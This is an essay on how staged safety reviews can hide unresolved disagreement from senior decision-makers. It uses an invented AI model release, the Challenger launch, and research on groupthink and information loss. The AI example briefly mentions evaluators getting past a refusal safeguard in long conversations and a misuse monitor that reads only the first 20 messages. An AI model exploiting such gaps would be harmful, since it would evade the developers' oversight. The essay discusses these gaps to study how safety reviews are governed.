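# Whether staged internal safety review hides unresolved disagreement from senior decision-makers

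## What a staged safety review is and how it can hide a disagreement

A staged review is a safety assessment that passes through two or more levels of an organisation, each reporting to the next. Space agencies run such reviews before launches, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) run them before they release a new model. Specialists at the lowest level examine the product. A senior decision-maker at the top, usually a chief executive, a board or a board committee, has final authority. The decision-maker rarely sees the tests and mostly reads what people at the levels below have written about them.

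Specialists often disagree about whether a product is safe enough, sometimes right up to the day of the decision. If the people between them and the senior decision-maker report only a single conclusion, the decision-maker may believe that everyone agrees when some of the best-informed people do not. The question is whether staging itself creates this false impression, and how often.

### An invented example

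Suppose a company wants to release its new AI model. Its engineers have added a safeguard that should make the model refuse to help anyone break into a computer network. Ten evaluators, whose job is to test for dangerous abilities, try to get around the safeguard, and two of them succeed in 9 of 60 very long conversations. The engineers patch the fault. Eight evaluators now think the model is safe to release. The two who found the fault think the patch blocks only the wordings they tried, and they want another month of tests.

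The findings then go up the chain:

| Level | Receives | Does | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten evaluators | The model and a test plan | Run the tests and judge the results | Several hundred pages of records, with their own views |
| Authors of the written assessment | The records and the views | Weigh the results and draft a conclusion | A 40-page assessment |
| Internal reviewers from other teams | The assessment | Look for gaps and weak methods | A corrected assessment with their sign-off |
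| Advisory group of senior staff | The assessment and a short summary | Discuss it for an hour and vote | A one-page recommendation |
| Chief executive | The recommendation, with the assessment attached | Approves or refuses the release | A notice of the decision |
| Board committee | The notice | Questions the chief executive and can halt the release | An entry in the board's minutes |

A sign-off is a recorded approval by a named person or group that lets a decision go ahead. Escalation means sending a question to a higher level because a lower one cannot or should not settle it. The reviewers in this chain could sign off on the assessment as it stands or escalate the two evaluators' objection.

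Real AI developers use chains roughly like this. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, internal experts draft a risk report, which the chief executive and a designated officer approve. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group makes recommendations, which company leaders approve or reject. OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

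By the time the chief executive in the example reads about the model, several hundred pages have been condensed into one. The two objectors can be left out without anyone lying, because "The evaluation team found the safeguard effective after a patch" fairly describes what eight out of ten people believe.

### Why organisations use levels

Part of the reason is that judging whether a patch is general or narrow takes specialist knowledge. A chief executive cannot rerun 60 conversations and make that judgement, and neither can most of the advisory group. NASA's governance directive (2023) sets out a more elaborate division of labour. Separate "technical authorities" for engineering, safety and health oversee each project, and NASA funds them separately from the project so that they do not depend on its manager.

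Another reason is that a large organisation makes many decisions at once, and its executives can give each one only a little attention. The case for filtering, discussed below, rests mostly on this constraint.

Levels also give an organisation several chances to catch an error. NASA wants people with no ties to a project to review it at key milestones, partly so that senior managers get an independent view. Suppose the reviewers at each of three levels miss one serious error in five. If they work independently, about one error in 125 gets past all three levels (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But if reviewers at the upper two levels read only a summary from the first, they can't catch an error that the first reviewers missed, and the whole chain misses one in five, the same as a single level. The benefit of extra levels therefore depends on how much of the original evidence and doubt reaches them.

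### Five outcomes of a disagreement

The two evaluators' objection can end in several ways.

Evidence may settle the disagreement. Suppose the team tries another 60 long conversations with new wordings, none gets past the safeguard, and the two dissenting evaluators change their minds. A disagreement is unresolved if at least one informed reviewer still holds a different judgement on safety when the decision is made, so this one has been resolved, and a chief executive who hears that the evaluators agree is correctly informed. If the evaluators had instead voted eight to two, the team would have a position, but the disagreement would remain because two people would still hold their original view.

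Two evaluators may never voice their disagreement if the company has announced a release date and their eight colleagues seem sure. One familiar explanation for such silence is groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a group putting agreement ahead of realistic appraisal. The people writing the assessment cannot report a disagreement they never heard about.

Someone may drop the disagreement before it reaches senior decision-makers. For example, the two evaluators might write a page explaining their worry, but the lead author leaves it out because he or she thinks the patch has dealt with it, or the advisory group discusses the worry and sends up a recommendation that does not mention it.

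Someone may report the disagreement in weakened form. The recommendation now includes the line "Some evaluators suggested further testing of long conversations, which will continue after release." This is true, but the chief executive does not learn from it that the two people who broke the safeguard oppose the release.

The chief executive may also receive the full objection and override it. She reads that two evaluators oppose the release, and why, but releases the model anyway. This is an informed override, a decision to go ahead by someone who knew of the objection and the reasons for it. It may be a terrible decision, but nobody hid the disagreement from her.

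A disagreement is concealed if it is unresolved and the senior decision-maker is unaware of its existence, its strength or the reasons for it when deciding, even if nobody meant to hide it. This happens when people stay silent about a disagreement, omit it from what they report, or weaken it. A disagreement is not concealed if the decision-maker understands it and overrules it, or if evidence has settled it.

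An objection can be known to one decision-maker and hidden from another. Suppose the chief executive knowingly overrides the two evaluators and then writes to the board committee that all safety reviews are complete. The committee is also a decision-maker, because it can halt the release, and the disagreement has been hidden from it.

Something like this happened at NASA in January 1986, on the night before the space shuttle Challenger broke up after launch. The shuttle's readiness reviews ran through four levels, from the contractors at Level IV to a senior headquarters official at Level I. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, argued on a conference call against launching in the cold. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's managers then reversed the company's position. The NASA manager Stanley Reinartz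 asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke up, although the engineers were still opposed. Reinartz confirmed to the Commission that he decided not to escalate the matter to Level II. William Lucas, who directed the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, heard a milder version, in which some people at Thiokol had been worried but everyone now agreed.

### Four questions that identify concealment

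Whether a disagreement was concealed depends on whether the decision-maker knew, before deciding, that someone objected, who it was, how strongly they objected, and on what evidence.

Each part can change what a sensible person does. An objection from the two evaluators who broke the safeguard deserves more weight than one from a colleague who never tested it. "They would prefer another month" and "they think release would be reckless" call for different responses. Without being told about the 9 conversations out of 60, the chief executive would not know to ask whether anyone has tried new wordings since the patch.

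By his own testimony, Lucas passes only part of this test. He knew that Thiokol people had raised a concern and that some of them had at first recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, but he did not know which people. He believed the matter was closed because a Thiokol manager had signed a document to that effect. The chairman asked whether knowing that Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight "almost to a man" would have changed his view, and Lucas said he was certain it would. That is easy to say after a disaster, and Lucas was outside the formal chain that approved the launch. But Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, who held Levels II and I of that chain, told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections at all, so they fail even the first question.

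A disagreement is concealed if the decision-maker did not know of it before release. If the objection is on page 31 of an attachment that the chief executive never opened, she did not know of it, even though she could have read it. Hearing about it the week after release does not count either. If two evaluators object and she never learns of it, the disagreement is concealed even if they are mistaken. It is not concealed if she overruled them with their evidence in front of her, even if they turn out to be right.

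### The case for filtering

One could object that review is meant to filter doubts. An executive could not use every doubt from every specialist, and a review chain that passed them all on would serve no purpose.

Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics for his research on decisions in organisations, made the classic version of this argument in a 1971 essay, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. He argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". A new unit in an organisation therefore relieves the others only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". By this standard, an advisory group that forwarded everything it received would add an hour's meeting without saving the chief executive any time. If each of the ten evaluators has six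 doubts and each doubt takes ten minutes to understand, the chief executive would have ten hours of reading about one model.

*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) recounts Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind during busy periods in world affairs. The ministry bought much faster printers, apparently without considering whether the foreign minister could read any faster.

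Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence failures, argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that leaders often hear correct warnings and dismiss them, so better communication would not have helped. He adds that leaders who are not experts have trouble judging between experts who disagree, and that when the data are poor and time is short, giving both sides an equal hearing strengthens the wrong arguments along with the right ones. Betts also describes how a false alarm can weaken later warnings. The Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, rated war likely in May 1973 and was wrong. He lost credibility, so in October, when he was right, he could not sway his colleagues.

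Hindsight is another problem. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) starts from the proposition that accurate signals are always somewhere in the pipeline before a major intelligence failure. If so, a buried warning found after a disaster was bound to be there. To show that the filter was bad, an investigator would also have to count the buried warnings that were wrong, but hardly anyone investigates launches that went well.

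Even organisations that have suffered because objections went unheard don't send every disagreement to senior decision-makers. *Dissenting Opinions*, a NASA training presentation, acknowledges that the agency has had tragedies in which technically sound views "were never heard by decision-makers". Yet *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar for NASA engineers (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), advises projects to handle day-to-day disagreements themselves and people to try to resolve issues at the lowest level first. A NASA team member can agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or raise a Formal Dissent, which goes to higher management. If someone takes the second option and nobody tells the decision-maker, the disagreement is concealed under the definition above, even though the person thought it too small to press. A simple count of concealed disagreements would therefore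 overstate the harm, which is a weakness of a strict definition.

In answer to the case for filtering, the political scientist Alexander George argued in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972) that executives should make sure each main option has an advocate, make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and look for faults in the process before these distort the choice. According to Caulfield's summary, the political scientist Karl Deutsch, responding to Simon in 1971, defended some redundancy so that a single bottleneck cannot eliminate relevant information. The historical record does not clearly favour either side. Betts compares two failures in a footnote. Before the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers paid too much attention to raw reports and too little to refined analysis. Before the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, warning signs went unheeded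 because they contradicted finished analysis that played down the chance of war.

Simon's argument is very strong against sending the chief executive all sixty doubts, but it seems much weaker against sending her the one that survived. That doubt fits in a short note: "Two of the ten evaluators oppose release. They broke the safeguard in 9 of 60 long conversations and believe the patch covers only the wordings they tried." She can read this in about fifteen seconds and have answers to all four questions. Betts's point about non-experts has more force here, since she still cannot tell who is right about the patch. But she can ask for the extra tests, delay for a week, or go ahead knowing what she is accepting without settling that question herself.

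Someone below the chief executive still has to pick that objection out of the sixty. In the example, the lead author chooses first, and the objection contradicts the lead author's conclusion.

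## How disagreement is lost inside one review group

The ten evaluators have to meet and agree on a team view before the lead author can leave anything out. Suppose each writes down a private verdict on the morning of the meeting. Six write "release" without hesitation, two write "release, probably", and the two who broke the safeguard write "wait a month".

The team lead opens the meeting by saying that the patch looks good and that she wants to send the assessment up by Friday, then asks whether anyone sees a blocker. Three of the confident evaluators speak first, and all are satisfied. One of the hesitant pair had meant to ask how many new wordings anyone has tried since the patch, but everybody else sounds satisfied, so he assumes he has missed something and keeps quiet. The other hesitant evaluator keeps quiet for the same reason. Then one of the objectors says she would be "more comfortable"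 with another month of tests, which is much milder than what she wrote that morning. The lead replies that testing will continue after release. The second objector sees that his colleague's comment has changed nothing, so he doesn't raise his own objection. The lead reads out a sentence for the assessment, "The evaluation team found the safeguard effective after a patch", and nobody speaks when she asks whether everyone can accept it.

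Four of the ten came in with doubts, but none of those doubts made it into the sentence. The two who hesitated showed what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which each person who disagrees stays silent because they believe they are alone. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, traces the idea to Richard Schanck, who wrote about it in 1932. The first objector weakened her own objection before anyone else could. The lead took silence for consent, although silence on the Challenger call had not meant consent. None of the four deliberately pretended to agree, though people do that too.

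Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s showed how hard it is to disagree with a group, even on a plain matter of fact. He asked people to compare the lengths of lines after everyone else in the room had given the same, obviously wrong answer, and many gave that answer too. It is much harder to judge whether a patch is general or narrow than to compare lines, so an evaluator who disagrees with the group has more reason to think that the others know better.

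### Janis's theory of groupthink

Irving Janis wrote the most famous account of such meetings, first in a 1971 magazine article and then in two editions of a book.

According to Aldag's summary, Janis thought that groupthink needed a fairly cohesive group, but that cohesion alone was not enough. Groupthink is more likely if the group is cut off from outsiders, if its leader pushes a favourite option, if it has no habit of making decisions methodically, or if its members have similar backgrounds. Stress also makes it more likely, especially when members have recently failed at something and see little hope of a better plan than the leader's.

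Janis expected groupthink to produce eight symptoms. Four concern how members see themselves and the outside world: they feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and stereotype their opponents. The other four affect what a decision-maker hears. Members censor themselves, put pressure on anyone who dissents and believe the group is unanimous when it isn't. Some become "mindguards", who shield the leader and the group from unwelcome information, for instance by taking an objector aside before the meeting and asking her not to bother the leader with her objection. Janis predicted that such a group would consider few options, ignore new information about the risks of its choice, make little use of experts and make no plan in case that choice failed.

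Janis drew his theory of groupthink from four American decisions that went badly. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of the research, lists them as the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences in 1941, the advance into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and the escalation in Vietnam from 1964 to 1967. For contrast, Janis used two decisions he thought had gone well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up to the failures and considered it his best example. The original cases can't test the theory, because Janis built it to fit them and knew how each had ended.

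Janis also meant "groupthink" more narrowly than most people who use the word. Aldag points out that Janis applied the theory to extremely stressful decisions under severe threat, and that he wanted to see practically all the symptoms, along with the conditions and the defects, before calling something groupthink. A routine release review probably falls outside the theory by that standard, even if several people in it keep quiet.

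### How the theory fared in tests

Matie Flowers ran an early laboratory test in 1977. As Esser recounts, Flowers formed groups of friends and groups of strangers, had them play school administrators, and asked them what to do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order in class. Each member had some facts that the others lacked. A trained confederate led each group in either a directive or a nondirective style. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and brought up fewer of the facts. Whether the members were friends made no difference, and Flowers suggested revising the theory to "eliminate cohesiveness as a critical variable".

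Later experiments mostly agreed about the effect of leaders. Richardson Ahlfinger and Esser (2001), in *Testing the groupthink model*, found that groups whose leaders promoted their own solution showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided faster. An experiment by Leana in 1985, which Esser also describes, bears most directly on concealed disagreement. Groups whose leader stated a preference early tended to adopt it, but their members expressed less agreement with it in private. Someone who saw only the group's decision would have thought the members agreed more than they did.

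Janis's claim that cohesion suppresses disagreement has much weaker support. Leana found more self-censorship in the less cohesive groups, the reverse of what Janis expected, and two other experiments in Esser's review pointed the same way. A meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality, although it found hints of harm in large groups held together by personal liking. People may find it easier to contradict a friend. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. When members held different clues, groups containing people who knew each other named the right suspect more often than groups of strangers. One defence of Janis is that people put together for an experiment may never think of themselves as a group, so the experimenters never created the cohesion he had in mind.

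Philip Tetlock and colleagues avoided that problem in 1992 by studying real decisions. They used historians' accounts to rate how groups had behaved in Janis's seven cases and three more that he had suggested, then compared the ratings with ideal patterns of groupthink and careful decision-making. According to Esser, all seven cases matched Janis's classification, as did the Chamberlain cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany. Two American rescue missions, for the crew of the ship Mayaguez and for the hostages in Iran, did not fit groupthink. Faults in structure and procedure, such as insulation from outsiders or a leader who favoured one side, strongly predicted the pursuit of agreement, while cohesion and stress did not. This is the best historical evidence for the theory, but it depends on historians who knew how each decision had turned out, and some of them may have read Janis.

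Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink. Researchers had rarely found the full set of predicted effects, and no study had supported the whole chain from conditions through symptoms to defects in decision-making. Few experiments had shown that groupthink conditions make decisions worse. Won-Woo Park then tested 23 of the theory's predictions in a 2000 experiment. By Aldag's count, two held up and seven others had statistically significant results in the opposite direction.

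Aldag concludes that the theory of groupthink survives because it makes an appealing story. Esser thought it was too early to judge. In a 2005 review, the psychologist Robert Baron argued that self-censorship, pressure on dissenters and a false sense of consensus are real, but that they occur in many ordinary groups without most of the special conditions that Janis required. Baron's reading seems to fit the evidence best. If he is right, the problem is more common than Janis's theory implies. In the evaluators' meeting, the lead's opening remark probably did more damage than any team spirit could have, and a lead can make such a remark without a crisis.

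The demand for one agreed sentence may also have hurt. Esser cites an experiment by Kameda and Sugimori in which groups that had to be unanimous made poorer decisions than groups that could decide by majority. A lead who wants wording that all ten evaluators can accept is in effect requiring unanimity.

Even when groupthink does occur, there may be no disagreement left to report. Clark McCauley reexamined Janis's cases in 1989 to see whether the advisers had come to believe in the plan or merely gone along with it. He counted six groupthink decisions, including an early one in the Cuban missile crisis. In two of them, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, some advisers agreed only in public. In the other four, they had persuaded themselves. A president who asked for everyone's honest opinion might have discovered disagreement in the first two cases, but probably not in the other four.

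### Facts that never come up

A group can also miss a warning when nobody is afraid to speak. Take the next group in the invented chain, the internal reviewers from other teams, and suppose there are three of them. Each knows some things that the others don't:

| Fact | Who knows it | What it suggests on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The patch stops all nine conversations that had beaten the safeguard | All three | Release |
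| The model refuses every harmful request in short conversations | All three | Release |
| Nobody has tried new wordings against the patch | Security reviewer | A gap to fill later, if long conversations are rare |
| A third of trial customers have conversations that long | Product reviewer | No problem, if the patch works |
| The system that watches for misuse reads only the first 20 messages | Monitoring reviewer | A minor flaw, if the safeguard holds |

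All three reviewers know the same two good reasons to release the model, and each has one concern that the others don't know about. Together, these concerns mean that a patch is untested, a third of customers could defeat it, and probably nobody would notice. If the reviewers all knew all five facts, they would want to wait. But they spend the meeting discussing the two facts they share, and all three approve the release.

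Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The facts that everyone knows favour one option, while the complete set favours another.

A fact is less likely to come up in a meeting when only one reviewer knows it. If each reviewer who knows a fact has a 40% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. A fact that only one of them knows comes up 40% of the time, and all three private facts come up in about one meeting in 16 (0.4³ = 6.4%). People also tend to mention facts that support what they already favour. If that halves the chance of each warning being mentioned, all three come up in one meeting in 125. Facts that everyone knows also get repeated, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes part of the problem to people's failure to correct for repetition.

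Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, proposed both biases and ran the classic experiment. Students in groups of four chose between three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones. Each member got a different two, so the group could have put together A's full profile by talking. The experimenters warned these students that the others might have information they lacked.

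Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with scattered information. In the groups whose reading was slanted towards B, support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after it. After the discussion, members of the groups with scattered information remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had read beforehand, but no more of its bad ones.

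Members' initial preferences strongly affected the outcome. In 25 of the 56 groups, three members started out favouring the same candidate and the fourth favoured another, and the fourth member's candidate never won. All seven groups that chose A despite scattered information had at least two members who favoured A from the start. Stasser and Titus had expected groups split between B and C to argue more and so discover A, but these groups did no better than the rest, so disagreement helped only if someone already favoured A.

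Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 such studies in 2012. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing in a naturalistic group*. But researchers built these tasks so that first impressions would be wrong. In most real reviews, the facts that everyone knows may well point to the right decision, and the experiments don't measure how often they point to the wrong one.

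*Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment that gave members the same preferences and paid them for good choices. The groups still picked the inferior option most of the time, which suggests that lack of effort doesn't fully explain why students choosing an imaginary president do badly. Expertise may not solve the problem either. *Making better decisions in groups* gives the example of a grant panel with mixed specialities, which may dwell on things every member understands, such as an applicant's track record. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* raises the possibility that groups overlook less when they believe their problem has a demonstrably correct answer, but the question of whether a model is safe enough to release seldom has one.

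Researchers disagree about how much of the failure comes from the conversation itself. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found that groups talked more about what everybody already knew, but that only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decision. That suggests groups would decide better if members shared what only they knew. But Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people partial information about job applicants and then a written discussion containing every fact. Hardly anyone found the best applicant even then, because people judged the new facts in light of the preference they already had. The three reviewers could likewise hear each other's unresolved concerns and still dismiss them.

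The same failure appears in recent work. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three used an online chat to choose between candidates for a faculty post. Between them, the members of each group held six private facts about the best candidate. Groups without help mentioned 1.7 of these facts on average, and 15 out of 46 chose correctly. Other groups had help from an AI model that, without access to the right answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement. Of these groups, 26 out of 46 chose correctly, whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

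The improvement is hard to interpret because Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and the groups with AI help were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may come from a third member going along with two who had already chosen correctly. When the model wrote to members privately, they did not reveal significantly more private facts about the best candidate than the unaided groups did.

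*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports the same problem in groups of AI agents. AI agents presumably have no careers to protect, so fear of the boss can't be the whole explanation. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) concludes only that a group can possess a fact without being able to use it, and warns against inferring that machines share a human bias.

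### Lost facts and silent objectors

The three reviewers all sincerely thought the model was ready. If the chief executive had asked whether anyone in their meeting objected, "no" would have been a truthful answer, so by the definition used here they concealed no disagreement. The hidden-profile experiments have the clearest numbers in this field, but they show that groups can honestly agree on a poor basis, not that groups hide disagreement. In the evaluators' meeting, by contrast, two people still opposed release when they left the room, and the sentence they had let through gave no sign of it.

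The two failures call for different remedies. A secret ballot would have revealed both objecting evaluators, and probably the hesitant pair. It would not have helped the three reviewers, who would all have voted to release. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* makes the same point with a jury. Three jurors all know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each also knows a different piece that helps the accused. Each juror sees two pieces for conviction and one for acquittal, so all three vote guilty, and the vote convicts even if it gives confident jurors more weight. If they shared all their evidence, they would find three pieces for acquittal and two for conviction. The reviewers needed someone to ask what each of them knew that the others didn't, not just whether anyone objected.

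Researchers can also confuse the two failures. Esser recommends experiments in which each member holds unique facts, so that an observer can measure self-censorship objectively by counting the facts members withhold. But the transcript has the same gap whether a member forgot a fact, thought it trivial or was afraid to mention it. Some of the evidence for self-censorship, including the missing facts in Flowers's groups, may be evidence of lost information instead. Leana's result is more convincing on this point because it is based on what members said in private.

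One failure can cause the other. The only evidence the objecting evaluators had was their own 9 conversations out of 60. If they had known how many customers have conversations that long with the model, the second objector would have had something new to say when his colleague's request failed, and the hesitant pair might have joined in.

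## How doubts are lost between one level of review and the next

Suppose the second objector regrets keeping quiet. After the meeting he writes the assessment's lead author a page explaining that nobody has tried new wordings against the patch and that he and his colleague oppose release until someone does. To reach the chief executive, his objection has to be passed on four times: from the evaluators to the authors, from the authors to the internal reviewers, from the reviewers to the advisory group, and from the advisory group to her.

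Everyone in the process has to shorten what they receive. The lead author turns his page into a paragraph under "Remaining limitations". The internal reviewers confirm that the assessment mentions the limitation, and write a covering note about two errors they found elsewhere. The person who prepares the advisory group's summary works mainly from that note, and lists "continue testing long conversations" among the tasks for after release. The group's one-page recommendation leaves out these tasks for lack of space.

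Each of these people passed on what the next reader seemed to need most, and each had seen less of the original evidence than the person before. None of them decided that the chief executive shouldn't know about the objection.

The case for filtering depends on officials passing on what matters most. According to Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, the economist Gordon Tullock objected that this overlooks whether each official has an incentive to pass on the best summary.

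### Uncertainty absorption

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described the basic mechanism, which they called uncertainty absorption. Someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence or the doubts about it. The next reader can hardly judge whether the conclusion is right and has to decide how far to trust the person who drew it. This gives a lot of influence to whoever is closest to the evidence.

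The evaluators' description of the patch as "effective" leaves out a great deal of uncertainty. If the team had run 20 trials with new wordings and none had got through, the evidence would be better than it is now but still not strong. A safeguard that fails in one long conversation out of ten would pass 20 such trials about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A careful author could write "effective" after no new trials, after 20 or after 2,000, so the chief executive cannot tell from the word how strong the evidence is.

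Experts can have respectable reasons for leaving their doubts out. *Communicating Uncertainty*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, says that some feel putting a number on their uncertainty would claim more precision than they have. It argues that decision-makers then have to guess how strong the evidence is, and may guess wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for a related problem at NASA, where the organisation's structure kept people from understanding what others knew.

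### How losses multiply

In the 1960s three economists argued that such losses build up with every level. One of them, Tullock, who had spent nine years in the American foreign service, compared official communication to the children's game of whispering a message down a line. In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), quoted by Econlib, he claimed that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and with the complexity of the message. A simple message such as "the model is safe" should therefore be passed on more accurately than a qualified one such as "the patch covers only the wordings we tried".

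Anthony Downs put more weight on self-interest. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), he proposed that officials distort what they send upwards, and that under common conditions the distortions accumulate with each level instead of cancelling out, giving people at the top a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. He also expected officials' biases to produce policies that take too little account of uncertainty, especially under time pressure. The 1964 paper lists these as bare hypotheses, and Downs developed the theory at length in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). He was writing mainly about government, but his definition of an official covers anyone in a large organisation whose own work a market cannot value, which would include a company's safety reviewers.

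In a 1967 article, Oliver Williamson thought that messages would degrade even if everyone in the organisation wanted the same thing. He relied on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's account of these experiments. In one, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous drawing, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Opinions and conclusions could be reversed along the chain, while the people who passed them on felt they had left out only unessential details.

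Williamson turned this into a formula. If a fraction *a* survives each step between levels, and there are *n* levels, the fraction that survives the whole chain is

A = aⁿ⁻¹

His *a* was the share of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out, so he was mainly modelling instructions passed down a hierarchy. The same arithmetic applies to an objection passed up. If the objection has a 0.8 chance of surviving each hand-over, its chance of surviving the four it takes to reach the chief executive is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. A fifth hand-over, to the board committee, lowers that to 0.33. To have a 90% chance of reaching the chief executive, the objection would need a more than 97% chance of surviving each hand-over.

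The 0.8 is an invented figure, and real ones are hard to find. *Corporate Hierarchy and Vertical Information Flow Inside the Firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) started from the observation that little is known about how hierarchies affect managers' willingness to pass information upwards.

### When the formula fails

The simple version assumes that every hand-over is equally likely to lose an objection. If instead the lead author passes on half of all objections and each of the three later levels passes on 95% of what it receives, an objection reaches the chief executive 43% of the time (0.5 × 0.95³), almost the same as before. But removing two of the later levels would raise this only to about 48%, whereas replacing the lead author with someone who passes on 90% would raise it to 77%. Someone who knows only how often objections reach the chief executive can't tell whether there are too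 many levels or one level is blocking too many objections.

The formula also assumes that objections that survive one hand-over are no more likely than others to survive the next. In practice, the same features, such as being technical or threatening to delay the release, probably hurt an objection at every hand-over. Suppose half of all objections are easy to pass on and survive each hand-over with probability 0.98, while the other half are awkward and survive with probability 0.62. The average at the first hand-over is still 0.8. After four hand-overs, 92% of the easy objections have survived but only 15% of the awkward ones. Overall, about 54% survive, which is more than the formula predicts, but the objections executives most need to hear about survive far less often than it predicts.

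Williamson also assumed that whatever one level loses stays lost. Two other economists, Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller, disputed this in 1980, arguing that effective monitoring could keep errors from piling up. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject their argument because a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. That is true when each person sees only the previous copy, but an internal reviewer can open the test records. If each level after the authors has a 30% chance of rediscovering a lost objection, the chance that it reaches the chief executive rises from 41% to about 63%, and adding more such levels would never push it below 60%.

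Removing levels has a drawback too, because each remaining manager has more people to listen to. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn give the example of a hundred workers, who need three layers if each manager handles ten people and four if each handles five. If two hurried hand-overs each preserve 60% of objections, 36% survive both, which is fewer than the 41% that survive four careful hand-overs at 80% each.

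Finally, an objection can arrive too weakened to be useful. The formula counts it as either surviving or lost, but "continue testing long conversations" preserves only part of it. If each hand-over has only a 60% chance of preserving the evidence behind the objection, that evidence reaches the chief executive 13% of the time, even if she hears far more often that there was an objection.

### What an average hides

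Using numbers seems to avoid this problem, since a number is harder to garble than an argument. Suppose the company asks all ten evaluators for the probability that releasing the model will lead to serious harm. Eight say 1%, and the two who broke the safeguard say 30%. The lead author has to report a single figure for the team.

The median (the middle value) of the ten estimates is 1%, the same figure the team would have reported without the two objectors. The mean is 6.8% (8 × 1% + 2 × 30%, divided by ten), which none of the ten believes. If the company refuses to release a model with a risk above 5%, the model passes on the median but fails on the mean. The author's choice between two ordinary statistics would decide whether the model passes, and the chief executive might never learn that there had been a choice.

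A rating in words loses even more. Suppose the company calls any risk below 10% "low":

| Estimates from ten evaluators | Median | Mean | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten say 1% | 1% | 1% | Low |
| Eight say 1%, two say 30% | 1% | 6.8% | Low |
| All ten say 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% | Low |

These two cases call for different decisions, but a reader given only the mean or the word "low" can't tell them apart. If all ten evaluators say 6.8% because they see the same remaining danger, another month of testing the patch may change nothing. If eight say 1% and two say 30%, they disagree about whether the patch stops new wordings, which a test could settle. The extra month would then be much more useful, because it could move everyone close to 1% or close to 30%.

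Averaging makes sense when people look at the same evidence and make independent mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. The evaluators don't fit that description well, because two of the ten spent days breaking the safeguard and the other eight may be relying on the same reassuring result about the patch.

### Reluctance to pass on bad news

The losses described so far can happen without fear or dishonesty, but doubts can also be lost because people dislike giving bad news. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this reluctance the MUM effect, short for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages" (Dibble, 2008, *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*).

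The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes a 1970 experiment whose participants believed they had come to compare deodorants. While they worked, they overheard that a man named Glenn Lester should call home at once for news, which was very good in one condition and very bad in the other. When Lester walked in, nine participants in the good-news condition immediately told him everything, compared with two in the bad-news condition. Those with bad news were more likely to tell him to call home without saying what kind of news it was. The advisory group's summary similarly mentions further tests but not the reason for them.

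These are small numbers, but later experiments found the effect again. Dibble had 165 people give a friend or a stranger a test score, and those reporting a low score waited longer before speaking. Friendship made no significant difference. In another of his experiments, with 114 people, the delay grew steadily as the scores got worse, so people may be keen to share good news as well as reluctant to share bad news.

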